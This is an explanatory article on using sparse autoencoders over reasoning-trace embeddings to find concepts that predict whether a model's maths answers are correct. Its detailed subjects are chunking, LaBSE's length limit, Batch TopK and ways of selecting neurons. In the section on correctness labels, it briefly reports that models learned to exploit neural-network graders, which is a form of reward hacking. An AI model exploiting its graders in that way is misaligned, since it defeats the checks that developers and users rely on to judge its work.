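# Sparse autoencoders trained on reasoning traces to find concepts that predict answer correctness

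## Reasoning traces, embeddings and sparse autoencoders

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs its input using only a few of its many units. Researchers can train one on a large collection of reasoning traces and look for units that are active mostly in solutions with right answers, or mostly in solutions with wrong ones. A language model then briefly describes what the texts that activate each unit have in common, and each description is listed with the difference in accuracy between solutions that fit it and those that do not. In Thai solutions to school maths problems, for example, accuracy was 36 percentage points lower when the text mixed several languages.

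Ki, Duh and Carpuat report that example in *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, an April 2026 study of four language models working in ten languages. They adapted the procedure from HypotheSAEs, a general method for finding which properties of a text are associated with an outcome. Movva, Peng and colleagues introduced HypotheSAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025).

### Traces and correctness labels

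A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek gave equal weight to rewards for correct answers and for following the required format. In maths, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to grade reasoning tasks because its developers had seen models learn to exploit such graders.

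The same check gives anyone studying the traces afterwards a correctness label for each one, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ki and colleagues used the program math-verify to extract the answers. They say they studied only maths partly because it provides a clear, checkable signal.

In one problem, Lloyd's hens lay 252 eggs a day, he sells them at $2 a dozen, and the model has to work out how much he makes in a week. A model with seven billion parameters, asked in Bengali, wrote a trace that translates roughly as: a dozen is 12 eggs, so one egg sells for 1/6 of a dollar; 252 eggs bring in 252 × 1/6 = 42 dollars a day; over seven days that makes 42 × 7 = 294 dollars. The answer is correct, so the trace is labeled 1. In another problem, a boy watches seven hours of television in a week, and the model has to work out how many half-hour episodes he watched on Wednesday.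 An English trace left out what he watched on Thursday and Friday and arrived at 10 instead of 3. It is labeled 0, although its first step, two hours for Monday and Tuesday together, is correct.

The label therefore depends only on the answer, not on the steps. A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measures how often this happens on grade-school problems whose derivations a program can check. At depth 15 on the paper's scale of problem difficulty, only 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 7.5% at depth 20 and 31.6% at depth 23. Doubling the amount of training did not help. A property associated with label 1 is therefore associated with correct answers, but on hard problems it is not necessarily associated with sound reasoning.

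Lloyd's trace is a few lines long. In the multilingual study, traces average 275 steps on the harder of the two problem sets, which has sixty questions from the American high-school competition AIME. Reading thousands of traces that long side by side is impractical, so researchers want to convert them into a form that a computer can compare.

### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate embedding model assigns to a piece of text. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Embeddings are useful because texts with similar meanings lie close together in that space. Ki and colleagues used LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, so that a passage in Swahili and its English counterpart should have nearby points.

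The individual numbers in an embedding mean very little, however. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues explain in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that an embedding model has to represent far more properties of text than it has dimensions. It therefore spreads each property over many dimensions, and each dimension contributes to many properties. The 412th number might rise a little for legal language, for lists and for French, so finding that it goes with wrong answers would not show which property is linked to them.

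### What a sparse autoencoder does

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into a set of intermediate values, a decoder turns those values back into a copy of the input, and training adjusts both until the copy is close. Copying is trivial without some constraint. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are good for, explains that the classic design has fewer intermediate values than input values, so the network must compress the input. A sparse autoencoder can have more intermediate values than input values, but only a few can be nonzero for any one input. The idea is that a single passage contains only a few of the many concepts found across a whole collection of texts.

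Write $e$ for the embedding of a passage, a list of $D$ numbers, and let the autoencoder have $M$ hidden units, here called neurons. (They belong to the autoencoder and have nothing to do with the neurons of the language model that wrote the passage.) The version in HypotheSAEs computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(e - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})\big)$$

$$\hat{e} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

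and training makes the following error as small as possible across all passages:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ from the embedding, multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ with one row per neuron, and adds another offset, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$. This gives each neuron a score, which is high when the embedding points in the direction that the neuron has learned. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The result, $z$, contains the neurons' activations.

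The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the embedding. Each neuron has one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is a direction in embedding space. The copy $\hat{e}$ is the sum of the active neurons' columns, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, plus an offset. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the copy over all $D$ numbers.

For example, suppose there are five neurons, $k$ is 2, and a passage gives them the scores 0.2, 1.5, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. The activations are then 0, 1.5, 0, 0.9 and 0, and the copy is 1.5 times the second neuron's column plus 0.9 times the fourth's, plus the offset. If the second neuron is active in passages that check a calculation and the fourth in passages about money, the autoencoder has broken the passage down into a lot of checking and some money. These descriptions come from reading the passages, because the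 network outputs only numbers. The numerical unit is commonly called a feature and the description in words a concept, and a concept can match its feature well or badly.

These equations don't include the correctness label. An SAE learns whatever directions help it reconstruct embeddings, and these may represent the topic of a problem or the language of a trace as easily as the quality of the reasoning. After training, the researcher tests separately whether a given neuron is related to correctness.

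### Text-level and activation-level autoencoders

Mathematically, $e$ can be any list of numbers, and the choice of $e$ determines what the neurons represent.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and revises it at every layer of the network. These lists are the model's internal activations, which it uses to produce the next token. An activation-level SAE takes them as input. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applies this method to reasoning traces. It had reasoning models answer 12,102 exam questions, which produced 430,122 sentences of reasoning. It then averaged the models' activations over each sentence at six layers and trained SAEs on the averages, with three neurons active at a time. The equations are almost the same as those above.

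Ki and colleagues train a text-level SAE, which takes embeddings of the finished text as input. The embedding and the active neurons would be identical if a different model, or a student, had written the same words. A text-level SAE therefore describes the written trace, which need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. An activation-level SAE describes what the model computed while writing the trace.

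An SAE trained on a model's activations also allows experiments that one trained on text embeddings does not. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tested whether features play a causal part in a small language model's behaviour. They gave the model sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice hands a snack to someone, so that the natural next word is "Bob". They then ran the model on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, recorded the activations of their SAE's features, and used these to edit the model's internal state as it processed the original sentence. The output moved towards that of the Vanessa version, with fewer edits than when they used principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. O'Neill and colleagues used a text-level SAE to edit embeddings and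 adjust the results of a search engine, but the reasoning model never uses the embedding, so editing it cannot change an answer.

An SAE that runs on one model's activations can also be used to study text from other sources. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, only to process existing documents, many of them written by other language models, and ran an existing SAE on its internal activations. They found that Grok-4, a model from xAI, points out ambiguities in a question more often than nine competitors. This finding is about the documents rather than Llama, and Jiang and colleagues stress that they study the data, not the model. Whether an SAE is being used to study the text or the reasoning model's internals depends on whether the activations come from the model that did the reasoning.

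Activation-level SAEs also give an incomplete picture of a computation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million units on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's copy, GPT-4's ability to predict text fell to that of a model with a tenth of its training compute. Text-level SAEs are further from the computation but have practical advantages. They need no access to the model's internals, so they work on any model whose traces are visible, and they are quick and cheap to run. Movva and colleagues report that a full run on 114,000 speeches from the US Congress took 18 minutes and cost $1.29.

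### From model activations to reasoning traces

SAEs are older than large language models. Early ones were applied to images, where their units detected simple elements such as edges. The current wave began in the autumn of 2023 with a study by Cunningham and colleagues, who aimed to separate the many meanings packed into each neuron of a language model. Weeks later, in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues applied SAEs to GPT-4 and argued for TopK, which sets the number of active units directly. Earlier SAEs had encouraged sparsity with a penalty on the total size of the activations, which also pushes the useful ones towards zero.

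Researchers began applying SAEs to text embeddings in August 2024, when O'Neill and colleagues trained them on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers. They had one language model name each feature and another predict, from the name alone, which abstracts would activate it. The predictions agreed well with the actual activations, with median correlations between 0.85 and 0.98 in astronomy and between 0.65 and 0.71 in computer science. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports that features of this kind score higher on interpretability than those from SAEs trained on model activations. This may be partly because the topic of an abstract is easier to describe than the role of a single token. Some embedding features also represent spelling rather than meaning. *Prism*, an essay on the features of an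 embedding model, applies the technique to its own title, and one of the active features is "Starts with letter 'P'".

In HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues added an outcome to predict. They predicted clicks from news headlines, star ratings from restaurant reviews, and the speaker's party from speeches in Congress. Headlines that mention surprise or shock, for example, drew more clicks. Of 60 candidate concepts across the three datasets, 45 still predicted the outcome on texts held back from training, compared with 24 for the best competing method.

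By then, large comparisons had shown that SAEs do worse than simpler tools at detecting a given concept in a text or steering a model towards one, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made them a lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that in all those tasks the researcher names the concept beforehand, whereas SAEs work best when nobody knows yet which concept to look for. Several of them also created HypotheSAEs, so they have a stake in the matter, but the distinction is reasonable. By that distinction, finding what separates right from wrong solutions is a task that suits SAEs, because the relevant concepts aren't known beforehand.

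Ki and colleagues took the remaining step in April 2026, with pieces of reasoning traces in place of headlines and correctness in place of clicks. They carry out the procedure separately for each model and language:

1. Embed. Cut every trace into chunks of up to 400 words and turn each chunk into an embedding. A chunk takes over the correctness label of the trace it came from.
2. Train. Fit a sparse autoencoder to the embeddings, without using the labels. This gives a table of activations with a row for each chunk and a column for each neuron.
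3. Select. Compute the correlation between each neuron's activations and the labels, and keep the 20 neurons with the strongest correlations, whether positive or negative.
4. Name. Show a language model ten chunks that activate a neuron most strongly and ten that do not activate it, and ask for a short description of the difference. This description is the concept.
5. Score. Subtract the accuracy where the concept is absent from the accuracy where it is present, which gives the separation score, and record the concept's prevalence, the share of texts in which it appears.

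## Turning traces into neuron activations

In one school problem from the multilingual study, Janet pays $500 for the material for a brooch and $800 to the jeweler who makes it. She then pays 10% of that to insure it. The task is to find the total she paid. One model, given the problem in French, adds the first two costs, considers what "that" refers to, takes 10% of $1,300, reaches $1,430 and rechecks the sum before answering. Ki and colleagues print this trace in English, at about 290 words. The first two steps of their procedure turn the trace into 256 numbers, most of them zero.

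### Cutting traces into chunks

Chunks hold up to 400 words, so the brooch trace is a single chunk. The AIME traces average 275 steps, or passages separated by blank lines, while the traces for the school problems average 19. If a step has about twenty words, which is only a guess, an average AIME trace has 5,500 words and makes 14 chunks. Each chunk takes the label of the whole trace, even if only one chunk contains the mistake.

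The chunk length follows the documentation of the HypotheSAEs software, in which Movva, Peng and colleagues recommend splitting anything much over 500 words into chunks of 250 to 500, because it is hard to tell from long documents what a neuron responds to. Ki and colleagues settled on 400 words because it was computationally efficient in practice. They decided against using single sentences or steps, which would have produced many short segments and required many more embeddings. They also decided against having a language model summarize each trace, which would have lost information and added cost.

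Some habits only show over several steps, which is a better reason for using long chunks than efficiency. For example, "So 500 + 800 is 1300" looks the same in a trace that goes straight to the answer and in one that keeps returning to the same sum. Efficiency is not a strong reason here because the dataset is small. Three responses to each of the 60 AIME problems make 180 traces, or about 50,000 steps, for each model and language, and Movva and colleagues report that a laptop with 8 GB of memory can handle up to roughly 500,000 embeddings.

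Ki and colleagues don't explain how they count words in Thai and Chinese, which do not put spaces between words. The README for their code refers readers to HypotheSAEs for the whole autoencoder analysis. A program that splits text at spaces would treat a whole Chinese sentence as one word, so a "400-word" chunk could contain an entire trace. Avoiding this requires either a tool that finds word boundaries or a limit in characters or tokens. Ki and colleagues mention that they let the cut fall inside a word, which suggests they did not simply split at spaces. Chunks in Thai and Chinese may still be longer or shorter than those in the other eight languages, which could cause some of the differences between the languages' neurons.

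### The embedding model and its length limit

LaBSE, which turns each chunk into an embedding, comes from Google. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, describe how they trained it on six billion pairs of sentences and their translations. For each sentence, the model had to pick out the translation from all the candidates in the same batch. With $N$ pairs in a batch, the loss in one direction can be written as

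$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(s_{ij}-s_{ii}+m)\Big)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the embeddings of sentence $i$ and translation $j$, which is high when the two embeddings point in similar directions. The loss is small when a sentence is much more similar to its own translation than to the other translations in the batch. The margin $m$, set at 0.3, lowers the true translation's score, so the loss is small only if that translation is more similar by a clear amount. Training adds the same loss for the opposite direction, from translation to original.

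LaBSE converts each text into a list of 768 numbers. In a test covering 112 languages, it found the right English translation 83.7% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier model.

Ki and colleagues say they chose it because it covers all ten of their languages, needs no paid service or further training, and led to more coherent concepts than RoBERTa and ModernBERT, which are not multilingual. The claim about coherence is based on their own impression from reading the concepts.

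However, LaBSE is a sentence model, and the chunks are far longer than sentences. When Feng and colleagues trained it to match translations, they used at most 128 tokens per text. They used up to 512 in an earlier stage, when the model learned to fill in missing words. *Are the Best Multilingual Document Embeddings simply Based on Sentence Embeddings?* (2023) gives 512 tokens as LaBSE's maximum input length.

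The standard download, which is for the Sentence Transformers software library, has an even lower limit of 256 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *LaBSE* page and *sentence_bert_config.json*, the model's settings file. Sentence Transformers' *Computing Embeddings* states that the library cuts off everything beyond the limit and that 512 tokens is about 300 to 400 English words. At that rate, 256 tokens is about 150 to 200 words, which is at most half of a full chunk.

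In the brooch trace, the cut would fall somewhere in the passage about insurance, so the total, the second check and the answer would not affect the embedding. HypotheSAEs computes embeddings through either OpenAI or Sentence Transformers, so traces were probably cut this way unless Ki and colleagues raised the limit, and their README doesn't mention raising it. Even with a 512-token limit, a chunk full of figures and formulas could be too long, since these tend to take more tokens than ordinary words.

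If the lower limit did apply, the neurons mostly reflect how chunks begin. For a school problem whose trace fits in one chunk, they mostly reflect the restatement of the problem and the first calculations. Chunks of 150 words would have avoided this, as would ModernBERT or OpenAI's embedding models, which accept about 8,000 tokens. However, ModernBERT is not multilingual, and OpenAI charges for its models.

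### What an embedding keeps and loses

Even when a whole chunk fits, 768 numbers cannot preserve everything in it. LaBSE was trained to pick out a sentence's translation from unrelated sentences in the same batch, and the topic is usually enough for that. A batch would rarely have included a near-copy with one wrong figure, so the model got little training in separating "10% of 1,300 is 130" from "10% of 1,300 is 160". Feng and colleagues also tried adding distractors chosen to be hard to tell apart from the translation, but these brought no further gain and the final model does not use them.

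This matters for mathematics, where changing one number can change the label. In the television problem from the previous section, the faulty trace uses the equation $0.5x + 1 = 6$, where $x$ is the number of half-hour episodes. The correct equation is $0.5x + 5.5 = 7$. The two versions could otherwise use almost the same words, so their embeddings would probably be very close.

LaBSE's embeddings preserve tone and phrasing better than details such as an arithmetic slip. Feng and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers could use the embeddings to distinguish positive from negative film reviews, subjective from objective sentences, and different types of question. The embeddings were competitive with those of models built for English alone. Doubt, repetition and restating the problem are closer to these properties, so the method is more likely to find habits that go with mistakes than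 the mistakes themselves.

LaBSE should lose information about language, because its training pulls the embeddings of a sentence and its translation together. Yet one of the Thai concepts in the study is about mixing several languages in a trace. Either LaBSE keeps some information about language, or the neuron for that concept responds to something else that is common in mixed-language text.

The autoencoder receives each chunk separately, with no information about its position in the trace, so it cannot represent a pattern such as planning early and checking late. But order seems to matter. In a separate part of their study, Ki and colleagues labeled each step by its function, such as planning or calculating, and compared the sequence of labels with that of the English trace for the same problem. On AIME, for all four models, similarity in sequence was more strongly associated with correct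 answers than similarity in meaning.

### From TopK to Batch TopK

The autoencoder described in the previous section uses TopK, which gives every chunk exactly $K$ active neurons (written $k$ there). That is too many for a short, simple chunk and too few for a complicated one. Ki and colleagues use Batch TopK, proposed by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda in 2024, which fixes only the average number of active neurons per chunk.

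Let $a_{ij}$ be the score of neuron $j$ on chunk $i$, before any selection. During training, the network processes a batch of $B$ chunks together and keeps the $B \cdot K$ highest scores in the whole batch:

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} \max(a_{ij}, 0) & \text{if } a_{ij} \text{ is among the } B\cdot K \text{ highest scores in the batch} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the HypotheSAEs default of 512 chunks per batch, and with 256 neurons and $K = 8$, this keeps 4,096 of 131,072 scores.

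A small example has three chunks, five neurons and $K = 2$, so six scores survive:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk A | 0.3 | **1.6** | 0.2 | **1.1** | **0.9** |
| Chunk B | **1.4** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Chunk C | 0.2 | **0.8** | **1.2** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The bold scores are the six highest. Chunk A has three active neurons, chunk B has one and chunk C has two. Ordinary TopK would have dropped neuron 5 from chunk A and activated a second neuron in chunk B that scored only 0.3.

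This rule has a drawback: whether a neuron is active on a chunk depends on which other chunks are in the batch. After training, the network therefore uses a fixed threshold $\theta$, which it has learned along the way, and keeps every score above it:

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij} & \text{if } a_{ij} > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.6 in the example. The three chunks keep the same active neurons as before. A new chunk with scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 has one active neuron, regardless of what else is being processed. In the real study, each chunk has about eight active neurons on average. The brooch trace, for instance, becomes a row of 256 activations, of which perhaps five or ten are not zero.

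Scores are only comparable across neurons if they are on a similar scale. HypotheSAEs helps by fixing the length of each neuron's decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, a neuron could have small activations and a long direction, or the reverse, and contribute the same amount to the copy of the input.

### Neurons that never activate

Selection creates another difficulty. A neuron whose scores are never high enough has no effect on the copy, so training does not adjust it, and it may stay inactive for good. Researchers call such neurons dead. Movva and colleagues follow earlier work in adding a second loss to revive them:

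$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z^{\mathrm{aux}} - (e - \hat{e}) \rVert_2^2$$

The term $e - \hat{e}$ is the part of the embedding that the active neurons did not reconstruct. The vector $z^{\mathrm{aux}}$ contains the activations of up to $2K$ dead neurons with the highest scores. The extra loss therefore trains dead neurons to reconstruct this remaining part. It has a weight of 1/32 in the total loss, so that reconstruction by the active neurons remains the main aim.

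HypotheSAEs counts a neuron as dead after 256 consecutive training steps without being selected. The school problems provide 250 × 3 = 750 traces for each model and language. If each trace is one chunk, a pass through the data takes two steps of up to 512 chunks each. The documentation's example trains for at most 100 passes, or 200 steps, which is too few for any neuron to count as dead. If Ki and colleagues used these settings, the safeguard against dead neurons had no effect for the school problems, and some of the 256 neurons may never have been useful.

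### Nested autoencoders

A larger autoencoder also tends to divide broad concepts into narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In Movva and colleagues' example of restaurant reviews, an autoencoder with 16 neurons might have a single neuron for mentions of price, while an autoencoder with 32 neurons might have separate neurons for high and low prices. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* also reports feature splitting in autoencoders trained on text embeddings.

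Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep the broad concepts as well. They have to reconstruct the embedding several times, using only the first few neurons, then a larger group that includes them, and finally all of them. For groups of 64, 256 and 1,024 neurons, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{3}\Big(\lVert e-\hat{e}^{(64)}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert e-\hat{e}^{(256)}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert e-\hat{e}^{(1024)}\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

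where $\hat{e}^{(64)}$ is the copy made with the first 64 neurons alone. Those 64 have to be useful without any help, which encourages them to represent broad properties, and the later ones can add detail.

Ki and colleagues considered ordinary TopK, Matryoshka and Batch TopK. They give reasons for the number of neurons but not for their choice among these three. Movva and colleagues say Batch TopK can produce richer and less redundant features, but they used ordinary TopK for their published results and had not tested Matryoshka thoroughly.

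### The number of neurons

Ki and colleagues describe their settings, $M = 256$ neurons with an average of $K = 8$ active per chunk, as a middle ground for the size of their dataset and the length of their chunks. They wanted enough neurons to separate broad phenomena, but not so many that several would mean nearly the same thing. They say their reasoning was "primarily guided by our own qualitative observations", since the output is a set of written descriptions.

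The HypotheSAEs documentation gives a rule of thumb based on the number of texts. The last column below is calculated from the others by multiplying the number of texts by $K$ and dividing by $M$.

| | Texts | $M$ | $K$ | Average texts per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 1,000 | 64 | 4 | 63 |
| Rule of thumb | 10,000 | 256 | 8 | 313 |
| Rule of thumb | 100,000 | 1,024 | 8 | 781 |
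| School problems (estimate) | 750 | 256 | 8 | 23 |
| AIME (estimate) | 2,500 | 256 | 8 | 78 |

The estimates assume one chunk per trace for the school problems and 14 for AIME, with a separate autoencoder for each problem set. Pooling the two sets would give about 3,300 chunks, still well below 10,000. By this rule, 256 neurons are too many, especially for the school problems, where 64 would be recommended. The average neuron for the school problems is active on only 23 chunks, and the naming step uses ten of them. The AIME chunks are also less varied than their number suggests, because they come from only 60 problems. There are more than four neurons per AIME problem, so some neurons may just identify a particular problem.

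Movva and colleagues chose $M$ and $K$ for their experiments by training autoencoders of different sizes, predicting the outcome from a fixed number of neurons in each, and keeping the size that predicted best on a separate set of texts. They chose 32 or 64 neurons for about 8,000 Wikipedia articles and 64 for about 17,000 bills from the US Congress. The outcome in those tests was whether a text belonged to one of the 5 or 15 most common topics, which were as specific as episodes of The Simpsons. For news headlines, they combined an autoencoder of 256 neurons with another of 32.

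They also measured how much information about the outcome the autoencoder loses, using AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Predicting from the full set of neurons instead of the embeddings lowered AUC by 0.08 on the headlines but by almost nothing on the speeches in Congress. They had about 14,000 headlines and 114,000 speech excerpts. A larger autoencoder did not help with the headlines, perhaps because there was too little text to train it. Each autoencoder in the multilingual study probably had even less text than the headlines provided.

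The documentation recommends first trying to predict the outcome directly from the embeddings with ridge regression, a basic linear model. If that fails on texts held back from training, the autoencoder is unlikely to find anything either. For reasoning traces, this check would show whether LaBSE's embeddings contain any information about correctness in each language. Ki and colleagues do not include this check in their description of the method.

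### Random seeds and random baselines

Training starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to different neurons. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training autoencoders on the internal activations of language models and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 neurons on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. TopK autoencoders varied more than the older kind that penalizes large activations, even when both had equally few active neurons. They conclude that the features are one useful way to break down the data rather than a complete list of what is there.

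That autoencoder was about 500 times the size of those in the multilingual study, so the 30% figure does not directly apply. A network with 256 neurons might be more stable because it can learn only the most common patterns, or less stable because it has so few chunks to learn from. Ki and colleagues compare their concepts across models and languages, but those comparisons also change the text, so they do not isolate the effect of the seed. Repeating the training with several seeds and keeping only the neurons that recur would take little compute, since a full HypotheSAEs run on 20,000 restaurant reviews takes about two minutes.

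In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues tested an autoencoder on artificial data built from known features. It accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that the neurons match the features that produced the data.

Using activations from real language models, they then compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed part of the network, such as the neurons' directions, at random values. The partly random versions did almost as well. They scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, while the trained ones scored 0.90. For detecting given concepts with a few neurons, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and for editing a model's behavior, 0.73 and 0.72.

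These experiments also used internal activations, but the concern applies to text embeddings too. Similar texts have similar embeddings, so even a random direction will tend to pick out chunks that have something in common, and a language model asked to describe them will usually find a plausible phrase. A sensible name is therefore weak evidence that training found anything. A direct test would be to run 256 random directions in LaBSE's space through the rest of the procedure and check whether they are as strongly related to correctness as the trained neurons.

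## Selecting neurons by correlation with correctness

The third step is the first to use the correctness labels, which each chunk inherits from its trace. Ki and colleagues select the 20 of 256 neurons with the strongest Pearson correlation with these labels, positive or negative.

For neuron $j$, with activation $z_{ij}$ on chunk $i$ and label $y_i$, the correlation is

$$r_j = \frac{\sum_i (z_{ij}-\bar z_j)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_{ij}-\bar z_j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

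where $\bar z_j$ is the neuron's average activation and $\bar y$ is the share of chunks with label 1. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the neuron tends to be more active in chunks from correct traces, and negative if it tends to be more active in chunks from wrong ones.

### Strength and frequency

The formula is easier to interpret for a neuron that is simply on (1) or off (0). Let $p$ be the share of chunks where it is on, $a$ the overall accuracy, $a_1$ the accuracy where it is on and $a_0$ the accuracy where it is off. The separation is $\Delta = a_1 - a_0$. The covariance of neuron and label is the share of chunks that are both on and correct, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated:

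$$\mathrm{cov} = p\,a_1 - p\,a$$

Since $a = p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0$, the difference $a_1 - a$ equals $(1-p)\Delta$, and the covariance is $p(1-p)\Delta$. The standard deviations are $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for the neuron and $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$ for the label. Dividing the covariance by both gives

$$r = \Delta\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

The denominator is the same for every neuron, so the ranking depends on the separation multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That factor is 0.5 when a neuron is on in half the chunks, 0.3 at 10% or 90%, and 0.1 at 1%. A neuron that is on in 1% of chunks therefore needs five times the separation of one that is on in half to reach the same rank.

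The table applies the formula to four concepts that Ki and colleagues found in the school problems, assuming 80% accuracy throughout. The separations and prevalences are for the named concepts and may differ for the underlying neurons.

| Concept | Separation | Prevalence | $r$ at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a phrase or step word for word (German) | −0.82 | 13% | −0.69 |
| Numbers its steps "first", "second", "finally" (Chinese) | +0.31 | 54% | +0.39 |
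| Questions the problem statement (Bengali) | −0.39 | 13% | −0.33 |
| Puts the final answer under a bold heading (Swahili) | +0.10 | 19% | +0.10 |

The Chinese concept ranks above the Bengali one, although its separation is smaller, because it is much more common.

Most neurons are active far less often than these concepts appear. An average of 8 out of 256 neurons are active at a time, so a typical neuron is active in about 3% of chunks. At 80% accuracy, such a neuron would have a correlation of −0.36 if it were active only in wrong traces, but only +0.09 if it were active only in correct ones, because accuracy can rise from 80% by only 20 points. The 20 selected neurons will therefore tend to be signs of failure on easy problems and signs of success on problems that a model usually gets wrong. Accuracy on the school problems was 12% for the smallest model in Thai and 99% for a larger one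 in English, so the lists for different models and languages may differ just because accuracy does.

Real activations also vary in size, and a few chunks with very high activations can change the Pearson correlation considerably.

### LASSO and separation score

HypotheSAEs offers two other selection methods. Movva and colleagues used LASSO for their published results. This method fits a single linear model to all the neurons at once:

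$$\min_{\beta}\;\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the list of $N$ labels, $Z$ is the table of activations, and $\beta$ has one coefficient per neuron. The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$. This kind of penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, which drops those neurons from the model. For labels that are 0 or 1, there is a logistic version,

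$$\min_{\beta}\;\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(Z\beta)\big) + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

where $\sigma$ converts each prediction into a probability and BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the true label a low probability.

Movva and colleagues use binary search to find a $\lambda$ that leaves exactly $H$ neurons with nonzero coefficients. They raise $\lambda$ when more than $H$ coefficients are nonzero and lower it when fewer are.

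The other method uses the separation score directly. It takes the accuracy on the $n$ chunks that activate a neuron most strongly and subtracts the accuracy on chunks that do not activate it at all:

$$S_j = \mathrm{mean}(y_i \mid z_{ij}\text{ among the } n \text{ highest}) - \mathrm{mean}(y_i \mid z_{ij}=0)$$

Separation ranks neurons by the size of the difference, regardless of how often they are active, so it can find rare but informative patterns as well as coincidences. Suppose a neuron is active on three of 750 chunks, all from wrong traces. At 80% accuracy, its separation is about −0.80, almost the same as for the German repetition concept, but its correlation is only −0.13. If the labels were random, each such neuron would have a 0.8% chance of this result, so about two in 256 would show it. A larger $n$ reduces the problem, but the example in the HypotheSAEs documentation uses 100,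 and the average neuron for the school problems is active on only about 23 chunks.

The methods also treat near-duplicate neurons differently. If two neurons are active on almost the same chunks and have correlations of −0.30 and −0.29, selection by correlation keeps both because it scores each neuron separately. Two of the 20 places then go to the same pattern. Selection by separation score has the same weakness. LASSO usually keeps only one, since the second adds almost nothing to the prediction, and the other place can go to a weaker neuron that adds new information.

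When two neurons are highly correlated, LASSO's choice of which to keep is largely arbitrary, as Zou and Hastie (2005) point out in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They prove that if two predictors are identical, their combined coefficient can be divided between them in any way without changing the predictions or the penalty. For example, coefficients of −0.2 and 0 are equivalent to −0.1 and −0.1. A concept that LASSO leaves out may therefore be as closely related to correctness as one that it keeps.

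Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds a second penalty on the squared coefficients, which gives identical predictors identical coefficients. As that penalty grows, the elastic net approaches a method that judges each predictor separately. With standardized activations, this amounts to ranking neurons by their correlation with correctness. Zou and Hastie note that such methods ignore all dependence between predictors but have worked well in practice, for example in studies of gene activity.

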